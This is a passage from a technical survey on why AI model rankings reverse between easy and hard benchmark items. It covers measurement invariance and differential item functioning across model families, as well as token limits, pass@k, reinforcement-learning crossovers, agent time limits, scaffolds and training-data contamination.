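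Stewart and colleagues also compared the correlations between items with random data and found more than one dimension. This is weaker evidence than the prediction results, because a single ability with items of varying difficulty could also produce extra dimensions in this comparison.

### Science and other subjects on MMLU

Fitting two abilities instead of one can improve prediction even when the difference between them is too small to matter much. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted results from 1,000 open-weight models on all 14,042 MMLU questions, once with a single ability and once with two. The two-ability fit had one ability for STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and another for everything else. This split followed the classification by MMLU's designers, so the results could not influence which questions went in each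 group.

The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965. A separate estimate from matched halves of the test, corrected for noise, was 0.977. The two-ability fit predicted hidden answers better than a single-ability fit by 8.2 standard errors, too large a difference to plausibly be chance. But log loss improved by only 243.6 in total over 703,696 answers, or about 0.0003 per answer. On HarmBench, going from the best single-ability fit to three abilities improved log loss by 0.064 per answer, nearly 200 times as much.

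Even a correlation of 0.965 leaves room for reversals. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the share of randomly chosen pairs that rank in opposite orders on the two abilities is

arccos(correlation) / π

which is about 8% here. These pairs are mostly close ones. If A leads B by one standard deviation in one ability, the chance that B leads in the other is about 0.5%. It is about 10% for a lead of half a standard deviation and 40% for a lead of a tenth. A second ability that hardly affects a leaderboard as a whole can therefore decide the order of two similar models.

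Paquin and Jain also estimated how well overall scores identify the best models for STEM work. Of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, 11 (22%) were not in the top 50 for STEM. This is weak evidence that STEM needs a distinct ability. STEM has only 3,153 of the questions, so its scores are noisier, and non-STEM questions dominate the overall score. When Paquin and Jain replaced the STEM subjects with random groups of 19 subjects, the figure was 22.4%. Someone who chooses by overall score could therefore miss some of the top STEM models, but the risk would be similar for many other selections of subjects.

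One of their analyses addresses whether stronger models lose more as questions get harder. They used the wording of each STEM question to estimate how many linked steps of reasoning it needed. At first, stronger models seemed to decline much faster as the steps increased, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. But simulated data in which stronger models did not decline faster gave a correlation of −0.90. Weak models score near 25% on four-option questions by guessing, however complex the questions are, and this flattens their curves.

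Paquin and Jain still found a small effect after including guessing in the fit. Each extra unit of ability made the log-odds fall by a further 0.086 for every standard deviation of complexity. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a model with one unit more ability would keep its lead until complexity was about 12 standard deviations above average. So this effect might slightly narrow the gap between two models but would almost never reverse their ranking. Anyone comparing slopes on a multiple-choice test should make the same correction for guessing.

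### Different strengths behind nearly equal totals

When two AI models have nearly the same total score, small differences in what the items require can decide which one leads. Luo and colleagues found that a small Phi-3 variant and a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 70B were only 14 right answers apart on BIG-Bench Hard. Exactly one of the two models was right on 2,158 of the 5,761 items (37%).

That much disagreement is consistent with a single ability. Under the Rasch model, two equally able AI models disagree on an item with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is each model's chance of answering correctly. This is 37.5% when P is either 25% or 75%. The evidence against a single ability is that each model leads on a different kind of question. The Phi model scored 92.0% on 250 questions about the order of adjectives, while the DeepSeek model scored 56.0%. On geometric shapes, the DeepSeek model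 led 55.6% to 21.6%. These opposite gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

A second dimension in the data may reflect a tendency to give the same answer rather than a second skill. Web of Lies, another task in the set, asks whether a person in a chain of statements is telling the truth. One model, BgGPT, got all 122 questions right when the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did exactly the opposite. Their totals were 49% and 51%, about what each would get by always giving the same answer. A third model did well on both kinds of question, so it is possible for one model to solve both.

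When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of which answer was correct, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th among 1,348 models, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. These shifts show how much a ranking can depend on what is counted, but not which ranking is right. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on answer labels such as "A" with rankings based on the text of the answers. The correlation fell from 0.980 to 0.882 when they removed the effects of the labels, so the adjustment moved the label-based ranking further from the text-based ranking it might have been expected to recover.

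Their map of AI models and items still improved predictions after they accounted for differences between tasks and correct answers. In ten tests on 100 models, log loss fell every time, from an average of 0.354 to 0.332. Answer habits therefore explain only part of the differences between models with similar total scores.

### The case for a single scale

Against all this, a single number predicts scores on many different benchmarks quite well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The project came from the research group Epoch AI, with two co-authors from Google DeepMind. It used 1,324 scores and this formula:

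score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is the logistic function. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. This is the 2PL formula with whole benchmarks in place of items, so a more capable AI model has the higher predicted score on every benchmark.

The fit explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Capability also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, although the fit to benchmark scores used no information about task length.

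Other studies provide evidence of a strong general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a general factor accounted for 65.6%, alongside a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

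These percentages depend on how widely the AI models vary in general ability. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 1 across all AI models, and a separate coding ability has a standard deviation of 0.3. If a coding score is the sum of the two, general ability accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.3²), or 92%, of its variation. Among a few leading models whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 0.2, it accounts for 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²), or 31%. A scale that is excellent for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 can therefore be poor for comparing two rivals released in the same month. In Ho and colleagues' data, GPT-5 was about one unit above the original GPT-4, while the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another.

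The exceptions fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the scale predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. In a related analysis, Greg Burnham found a second component, which he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe capability and suggest extending the method to use several.

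Average benchmark scores also can't show whether two models swap ranks between a benchmark's easy and hard items. A single scale is a sensible starting point for broad comparisons, but it provides little evidence about a suspected reversal between similar models.

### Measurement invariance

Adding abilities is one way to explain why some AI models do unexpectedly well on some items. Another is that the items work differently for different groups of AI models. The concept that psychologists use for this is measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

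F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

X is the set of answers, and F is their probability distribution. For models of the same ability, this distribution should not depend on the group. A test can be invariant even if the groups differ in average ability. For example, if Llama models are weaker than Qwen models, they should score lower.

Researchers usually test invariance in stages. With scores on a continuous scale, they write the score on each item as

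item score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

and check how much of this formula the groups share.

| Level | What the groups share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which abilities | Loadings and intercepts |
| Metric | The above, and the loadings | Intercepts |
| Scalar | The above, and the intercepts | The amount of noise |

Suppose an item has a loading of 10 in both groups, but an intercept of 20 in one and 30 in the other. An extra unit of ability adds 10 points in either group, so the item has metric invariance. But two AI models with an ability of 3, one from each group, would have expected scores of 50 and 60, so the item lacks scalar invariance. Comparing groups by their average scores requires scalar invariance.

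For right-or-wrong items, the loading corresponds to discrimination, and the intercept is discrimination times difficulty with the sign reversed. Under the 2PL model, an item is invariant if its difficulty and discrimination are the same in every group.

Sühr and colleagues argue that evaluators can't assume invariance between AI models. By their count, MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training an AI model further on law could raise its total score considerably, but it would be odd to conclude that its general intelligence had risen. The total would mean something different for that AI model than for one without the extra training.

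### Items that favour one group

When invariance fails on one item, psychologists call it differential item functioning, or DIF. DIF is uniform if the same group has the advantage at every level of ability. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 in two families of AI models, but a difficulty of 0 in family G and 0.5 in family H. At an ability of 0, models in G succeed 50% of the time and models in H 38%. At an ability of 2, the rates are 88% and 82%.

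DIF is non-uniform if the advantage depends on ability. For example, if an item has a difficulty of 0 in both families but a discrimination of 2 in G and 0.5 in H, G has the advantage at abilities above 0 and H has it at abilities below 0.

DIF can reverse a ranking when it is concentrated in the hard items. Suppose model A, from family G, has an ability of 1.2, and model B, from family H, has an ability of 1.0. On easy items of difficulty 0, A leads by 77% to 73%. If the hard items have a difficulty of 1 for family G but 0.5 for family H, B leads on them by 62% to 55%, even though A has more ability.

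### How to test for DIF

The first step is to match AI models on ability, usually by sorting them into bands by their total score or fitted ability. Matching is essential because a stronger family will do better on most items even without DIF. The evaluator then compares the families on one item at a time within each band. The standard method is the Mantel-Haenszel test. Suppose a band contains 50 AI models from each family:

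| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Family G | 40 | 10 |
| Family H | 30 | 20 |

The odds of success are 40/10 = 4 for G and 30/20 = 1.5 for H, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5, or 2.67. A ratio of 1 would mean the item favours neither family. For this band alone, the p-value is about 0.03.

The test combines the bands using

odds ratio = sum of (G right × H wrong / band size) / sum of (G wrong × H right / band size)

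If 20 of 50 G models and 10 of 50 H models in a lower band get the item right, that band's odds ratio is also 2.67. The combined odds ratio stays at 2.67, and the p-value falls to about 0.002. By a common convention, a significant odds ratio above roughly 1.9, or below its inverse of 0.53, counts as large DIF.

Combining bands can hide non-uniform DIF, because G's advantage in one band may cancel H's in another. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting success from ability, family and the product of the two. If including the product improves the prediction, one family's advantage over the other depends on ability.

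The scores used for matching may include items with DIF, so the evaluator removes the flagged items, matches the AI models again on the remaining ones, and retests every item. Psychologists call this purification. After a few rounds, the evaluator refits the item response model, giving each unflagged item one difficulty for all families and each flagged item a separate difficulty for each family. If A and B then keep the same order on the unflagged easy and hard items, DIF is a plausible explanation for the reversal.

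Purification works only if enough items are fair. If every item were half a unit harder for H, the results would be the same as if H had half a unit less ability. If most of the hard items favoured H, purification could keep those and discard the fair ones.

Testing hundreds of items also produces false alarms, about 20 in 400 at the 5% level. To guard against this, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and set the cutoff using the largest statistics in them.

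Tests of this kind can flag a large part of a benchmark. Paquin and Jain used 319 Llama models as the reference group for MMLU and matched models in ten bands. They found moderate or large DIF on 42.9% of items for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. These rates were about seven percentage points higher for STEM items than for other items. But the 1,000 models include only 50 combinations of base family and size, so the groups contain much less independent evidence than their sizes suggest.

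### Model families and near ties

Finding DIF doesn't show that it changes any rankings. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, from September 2026, tested whether it does on five benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. It compared five model families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral (including Mixtral) and Phi.

Qiaoyuan Zheng and Yiqu Yang first divided the people and organisations that had uploaded the models into two halves. They fitted a multidimensional statistical model to the models from one half. It had between 8 and 128 dimensions and did not include family. They then measured how far each family's success on an item differed from its predicted success. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items that varied least between families.

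They made this selection separately within each subject and up to four difficulty levels, and weighted the selected items to preserve the original mix. They then scored the other half's models on these items and repeated the process with the halves swapped, so no model's results influenced which items it was scored on.

Overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's rank correlation between the full and selected tests was 0.90 to 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all model pairs from different families changed order. Nearly tied pairs changed order much more often. For comparison, the study made 1,000 random subtests with the same length and mix of subjects and difficulties.

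| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

In HellaSwag, models choose how a passage continues, and in WinoGrande they choose which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. On MMLU-Pro, when two models nearly tied on the full test, their order there predicted their order on the low-DIF items only slightly better than a coin toss. In the first four benchmarks, the low-DIF items reversed more pairs than any of the 1,000 random subtests. WinoGrande showed no excess of reversals, but it has only 1,267 items, and a random half of them already reversed about a third of near ties.

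The effect extended beyond gaps of one point. Among all pairs of models up to five points apart on MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF items reversed the order of 23.6%, compared with 4.5% for random items. The effect also didn't come from choosing items that separate models poorly. When the random subtests matched the low-DIF items in how well they separated models, the reversal rate for low-DIF items was still 14 to 24 percentage points higher on the first four benchmarks.

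Family differences explain only part of the excess. Near-tied pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones. The extra effect for pairs from different families was 7 to 18 points. No family benefited consistently across the benchmarks, so the results don't show that one family has been overrated.

The DIF itself was partly repeatable. When the data were split in half, 32% to 39% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. WinoGrande's DIF was also repeatable, so repeatable DIF doesn't always affect rankings. Two language models labelled the items' content, but no subject or style they labelled reliably explained the DIF.

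The main doubt is whether the study fully removed differences in ability. A different fitting method reduced the excess to 23.1 points on MMLU-Pro, 12.0 on HellaSwag, 9.2 on MMLU and 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard. All four remained significant, but the size of the effect depends on the method. Some of the remaining excess could come from abilities that neither fit captured.

The selected items had roughly the same difficulty mix as the full tests, so a change in that mix can't explain most of these reversals. If two nearly tied models change places between easy and hard items, they might also change places between two sets of equal difficulty. A good control is to repeatedly split the items into sets of equal difficulty and count how often the order changes.

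### The same test in other languages

Invariance can also be tested by comparing language versions of a test instead of groups of AI models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, from November 2026, gave 102 language models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models the same 400 academic questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

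The usual matching doesn't work here, because a model may have less ability in Swahili than in English. The researchers used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English. They then tested whether each of the other items had become unusually easy or hard in that language.

On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics items and 31.8% of the academic ones shifted significantly in difficulty. The rates were highest for Swahili and Telugu in mathematics, at 63% each, and for Swahili in academic questions, at 69%. The average shift was 1.14 units in mathematics and 1.50 in academic questions. Across both tests, that would change a model's chance of solving an item by about 22 percentage points if the chance had been 50%.

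The exact rates depend on the anchors, which the researchers chose from the same results, but the shifts are common enough to matter. When translation makes a test harder, it doesn't make every item harder by the same amount, so a model that drops in the ranking on the Swahili version may have trouble with particular translated items rather than with hard questions in general.

Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means all the languages rank the items identically, the mathematics items scored 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination under the 2PL. An evaluator who reuses item values from one language in another should therefore prefer the Rasch model.

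### When a second ability looks like DIF

A DIF test matches AI models on one number. If success depends on two abilities, AI models with the same number can have different strengths, and the test may flag items that aren't biased for or against any family.

A hypothetical test has equal numbers of the recall and planning items from earlier. Every model in family G has a recall ability of 2 and a planning ability of 0, while every model in family H has a recall ability of 1.2 and a planning ability of 0.8.

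| | Family G | Family H | Odds ratio, G to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items (recall) | 88% | 77% | 2.23 |
| Hard items (mostly planning) | 45% | 57% | 0.62 |
| Whole test | 67% | 67% | |

The families match on total score, so the DIF test would treat them as equally able. With enough models, it would flag every easy item as favouring G and every hard item as favouring H, even though the formula for each item is the same in both families. Matching the models on both recall and planning would remove the apparent DIF.

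Something like this seems to have happened on HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. When they matched the models on a single ability, a few items favoured one developer. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models on the ability specific to that kind of item. A second ability is a natural explanation, but with so few models, the more specific comparison could also have missed real DIF. Stewart and colleagues don't rule out differences between developers in particular areas.

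The choice between the two explanations depends partly on what the test is for. If the evaluator wants to measure planning, among other things, the hard items belong in the test, and the results should include a separate planning score. If the hard items favour H only because their format resembles H's training data, the evaluator may want to replace them. Statistics can show that H does better on the hard items, but the evaluator has to read the items to decide whether that advantage should count.

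### Why two single models are not two groups

Someone investigating a reversal usually has two AI models rather than two families of models, and a DIF test can't compare them as groups of one. With only one answer from each model per item, the test couldn't distinguish an item that favours a whole group from one that happens to suit a particular member.

Running each model 50 times doesn't solve the problem. If A solves an item 40 times and B solves it 30 times, the table has the same numbers as the one for 50 models from each family, and the odds ratio is again 2.67. But the ratio now shows only that A is more likely than B to solve that item. A may be more able overall, may have been trained on the topic, or may handle the format better. To attribute the difference to a family, an evaluator has to check whether it recurs across several of its models and exceeds the usual variation among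 equally able models.

It isn't clear how many members are enough. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models per developer, but describe this as a practical rule that nobody has validated. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't even agreed whether to treat an AI model as an individual or as a population of possible answers.

Results from only two AI models, A and B, can still help test for a second ability. The evaluator fits two statistical models, one with a single ability and one with two, to the answers of many other AI models and keeps the resulting item values fixed. Under each fit, the evaluator estimates A's and B's abilities from half of their answers, including both easy and hard items, and checks the predictions against the other half. In the recall and planning example, the two-ability fit should predict that A gets about 45% of the remaining hard items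 right and B about 64%, while the one-ability fit would have to put the same AI model ahead on both easy and hard items. If neither fit predicts the reversal, the cause may be specific to A or B, or to how the evaluator ran them.

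## Checking token limits, repeated attempts, tools and training exposure

Two models can swap ranks on the same test items when an evaluator changes their token limit, number of attempts, time limit or software tools. Training exposure, meaning that a model has already seen some of the items, can have the same effect. To isolate a cause, the evaluator changes one condition at a time for both models and checks whether their order changes.

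### Token limits

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open-weight models the same questions under seven token limits, from 64 to 4,096. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school word problems), MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Running out of tokens before answering counted as a wrong answer.

On GSM8K with a 256-token limit, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. With a 4,096-token limit, GPT-OSS scored highest at 94.9%, Qwen-3 32B rose from about 8% to 91.7%, and LLaMA scored about 78%. The leader's margin at either limit is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both).

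The same data show how a token limit can produce a reversal between easy and hard items.

| Token limit | GSM8K: GPT-OSS | GSM8K: LLaMA | MATH-500: GPT-OSS | MATH-500: LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 79.2% | 76.6% | 30.0% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 92.3% | 76.3% | 48.2% | 63.3% |
| 4,096 | 94.9% | 77.6% | 70.8% | 67.1% |

With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS leads LLaMA by 16 points on the easier benchmark and trails it by 15 on the harder one. With a limit of 4,096, GPT-OSS leads on both, although its lead on MATH-500 could be chance (p = 0.11). Harder problems usually need longer answers, so a limit that hardly affects a model on easy items can cut off many of its answers on hard ones. Someone who tested only at 1,024 tokens might wrongly conclude that LLaMA was better at hard mathematics.

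To separate unfinished answers from wrong ones, Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models at the 4,096-token limit using only items that all four had finished. On the 1,264 remaining GSM8K items, GPT-OSS still led Qwen, by 95.9% to 93.2%. On MATH-500, Qwen now led with 86.7%. GPT-OSS had come first on the full test because it finished more of its answers.

Qwen writes long answers and probably runs out of tokens mostly on items it finds hard, so dropping those items biases the check in its favor. On GPQA, Qwen failed to finish 59.7% of its answers, and only 71 items remained. A better test is to rerun the unfinished items with a higher limit until almost all are finished. That would also help settle whether the 2,048-token cap caused DeepSeek-R1's fall on the belief questions.

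Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found 1,193 cases in which a model finished its answer under two token limits but was right only under the lower one. They attribute these to overthinking, but variation between runs is a likelier explanation. Their prompts don't mention the limit, and they ran the models at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model give the same output every time. A model that finished under the lower limit should therefore have repeated its answer under the higher one. LLaMA-3 8B, which ran on three providers' servers, accounts for 712 of the cases. Running each model twice at the same limit would show how much its answers vary between runs.

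### Success in k attempts

If a model has probability p of solving an item on each try, and the tries are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A test's score is the average of this over the items. Suppose model A always solves half the items and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each item.

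| Tries per item | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | A by 20 |
| 2 | 50% | 51% | B by 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 76% | B by 26 |

Extra tries don't help A, because it solves each item either every time or never. In general, if two models have the same average score on one try, the one whose chance of success varies more between items gains less from extra tries.

Allowing many tries also magnifies differences between models that are invisible at one try. A model with a 1% chance of solving an item on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, compared with 2.5% for a model with a 0.01% chance per try.

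Evaluators usually run each item n times, with n larger than k, and count the c successes. They then calculate the share of possible sets of k runs that contain at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With three successes in ten runs, the estimate for two tries is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

Giving models different numbers of tries can change their ranking. In the first worked example, B led A by 35% to 20% on the hard items. If A had a 20% chance of solving each item per try and got four tries to B's one, A would score 59%. Published scores don't always use the same number of tries, so the number of tries is worth checking first.

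### Base models and reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known reversal of this kind. It compares base models with versions that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program verified as correct. The trained versions did better with one try at each problem, but the base models overtook them on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 tries.

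Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model find solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve. A base model with many tries may just guess the right number, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest problems from the AIME school competition, the counts were five of six and four of six, but six problems are too few to be conclusive.

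In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by counting a try as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning several times per answer. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of tries up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and training did not improve results on Minerva. So guessing explains some of the base models' gains from extra tries, but probably not all.

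The curves may only appear to cross. To test for a real crossing, Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, required evidence that the trained model was ahead at some number of tries (k) and behind at a larger one, with a correction for checking many values of k. Four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used appeared to fall behind at between 25 and 74 tries. Three failed the test, and the fourth passed narrowly, before any correction for the number of models tested.

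Like the crossover test for easy and hard items, this test can easily miss a real crossing. For one trained model, ProRL-1.5B, Yang estimated that 1,000 problems with 256 tries each would reveal a true loss of the expected size only 21% of the time. Adding problems helps more than adding tries. With about a million answers in total and a strict significance threshold, the chance of detecting another model's loss was 88% for 4,000 problems with 128 tries per model on each, but 49% for 1,000 problems with 512 tries.

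The token limit also affected which model ranked higher. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B stayed ahead of its base model at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, appeared to fall behind at 16,000, and clearly fell behind at 32,000. The base model writes longer answers and failed to finish 31% of them at the lowest limit, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR.

Yang then ran four trained models on 1,060 competition problems that weren't in DeepScaleR's training data, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

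| Trained model | Gap at 1 try, in points | Gap at 128 tries, in points | Crossing supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

A plus sign means that the trained model led. The base model still left more answers unfinished than either 1.5B model, which should have lowered its score, so the token limit doesn't explain its lead at 128 tries. This is good evidence that some crossings are real, but they are small and don't always occur.

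Yang's data contradict the idea that training helps on easy problems and harms on hard ones. The base model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 tries each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Training improved results on hard problems on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve, the trained model kept repeating a wrong answer. So when two models' rankings reverse as the number of tries rises, that is not evidence that they also reverse as difficulty rises.

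Other results suggest that Yue and colleagues were too pessimistic about what the training can add. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable during training, although losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), success within 1,024 tries rose early in training and then levelled off, while success on a single try kept rising. How a trained model compares with its base when both get many tries may depend on when its developers stopped training.

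### Working time

For agents that work for hours, the limit is often time. RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, originally had seven machine learning research tasks. AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts led when both had more time. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, then-leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts over eight hours. Running an agent several times and keeping its best result raised its ranking considerably, so the comparison also depended on how the agents' time was divided into attempts.

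Later models largely closed the eight-hour gap. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, counted a run as a pass if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives pass rates from METR's logs:

| Model | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
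| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Opus 4.6 therefore nearly always matched the average expert's result from a full working day. The pass mark is too low to show whether the model would beat the best experts, or experts who had several days.

More time can also change which tasks are hard. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write training data, gave the model kimi-k3 either 45 or 180 minutes on the same 24 tasks. The model's overall score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 with the longer limit. It did best on the tasks based on AutomationBench when it had 45 minutes (0.31, against 0.18 for Terminal-Bench-Science), but best on those based on Terminal-Bench-Science when it had 180 (0.62, against 0.56 for AutomationBench). The 180-minute gap is small for two runs per task, but the change suggests that difficulty levels from one time limit may be unreliable for interpreting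 scores from another.

Each time limit needs its own run, because an agent's score two hours into an eight-hour run may not match its score at the end of a two-hour run. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro scored differently after the same elapsed time depending on the total time it had been told it had, apparently because it explored more when the limit was longer.

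Equal limits don't guarantee equal effort either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents each spent less than half of their budget for model use, and one stopped seven hours before its deadline. If one model gives up early on hard tasks, its low score may be a poor measure of what it could do if prompted to continue. An evaluator can test this by prompting both models to continue whenever they stop early.

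### Agent software and tools

An agent's score also depends on the software, often called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. In February 2026, METR tested whether its own scaffolds were lowering models' scores. It compared its scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best. METR then resampled the results many times and recalculated the 50% time horizons. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is significant, so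 the specialised products gave no clear advantage.

METR ruled out some simpler explanations. Some correct answers had failed because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also worried that Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. Some of the remaining failures came from how the models used the products. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes wasted some of its limited queries by not printing the results.

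Despite these results, scaffolds could still affect rankings. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so giving both models the same scaffold could favour one of them. METR also compared overall horizons, where a disadvantage on short tasks could cancel out an advantage on long ones.

An evaluator can test the scaffold's effect directly by running both models with both scaffolds. Suppose A scores 60% with the first and 50% with the second, while B scores 52% and 58%. A leads by 8 points with the first scaffold, and B leads by 8 with the second. If each uses its better scaffold, A leads by 2. An evaluator who wants to know how the models do under identical conditions needs the first two comparisons, and one who wants to know how well each can do with suitable software needs the third. To explain a reversal, the evaluator should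 make the comparison separately on easy and hard tasks.

### Training exposure

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, because specialists often write the hard ones under controlled conditions and share them less widely. This difference in exposure can reverse model rankings between easy and hard tests.

Suppose that, on items neither model has memorised, model A scores 70% on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones, while model B scores 80% and 35%. B is better at both levels. If A has memorised 60% of the easy items in a test and always gets those right, its easy score becomes 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88%. A then leads by 8 points on the easy items and trails by 15 on the hard ones. A would lead on the easy items if it had memorised more than a third of them.

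Testing models on new questions of the same kind is the clearest way to check for training exposure. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions and compared it with GPT-4o mini.

| Questions | Memorising model | GPT-4o mini | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 memorised | 100% | 84.5% | memorising model by 15.5 |
| 100 fresh | 74% | 81% | GPT-4o mini by 7 |

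The small model scored about 10 points lower on the fresh questions even before the extra training, so they may have been somewhat harder. After the training, the drop was 26 points, so memorisation accounts for about 16 of them. By the formula for separate samples, the change in the gap between the two models is about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence that memorisation inflated the small model's score. The evidence that GPT-4o mini is the better model is weaker, because its lead on the fresh questions is only about 1.2 standard errors.

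When new items aren't available, the evaluator can alter the old ones. *SPENCE* (2026) reworded questions that ask a model to write a database query, and ranked the new versions by how much their sentence structure differed from the original. On three older benchmarks, every model's accuracy tended to fall as the difference grew. On BIRD, a newer benchmark, most models showed no clear trend. Exposure to the older questions during training is a plausible explanation. Rewording can also make a question harder in itself, but that would probably have lowered accuracy on BIRD too.

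Searching the training data for copies of the items is less reliable, even when the developer allows it. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a search for matching text misses paraphrased items, which can still inflate scores. A match doesn't prove that the score is inflated either, because a model can memorise an item without using it to answer. The relevant evidence for a reversal is whether the model's lead shrinks on fresh or altered items.

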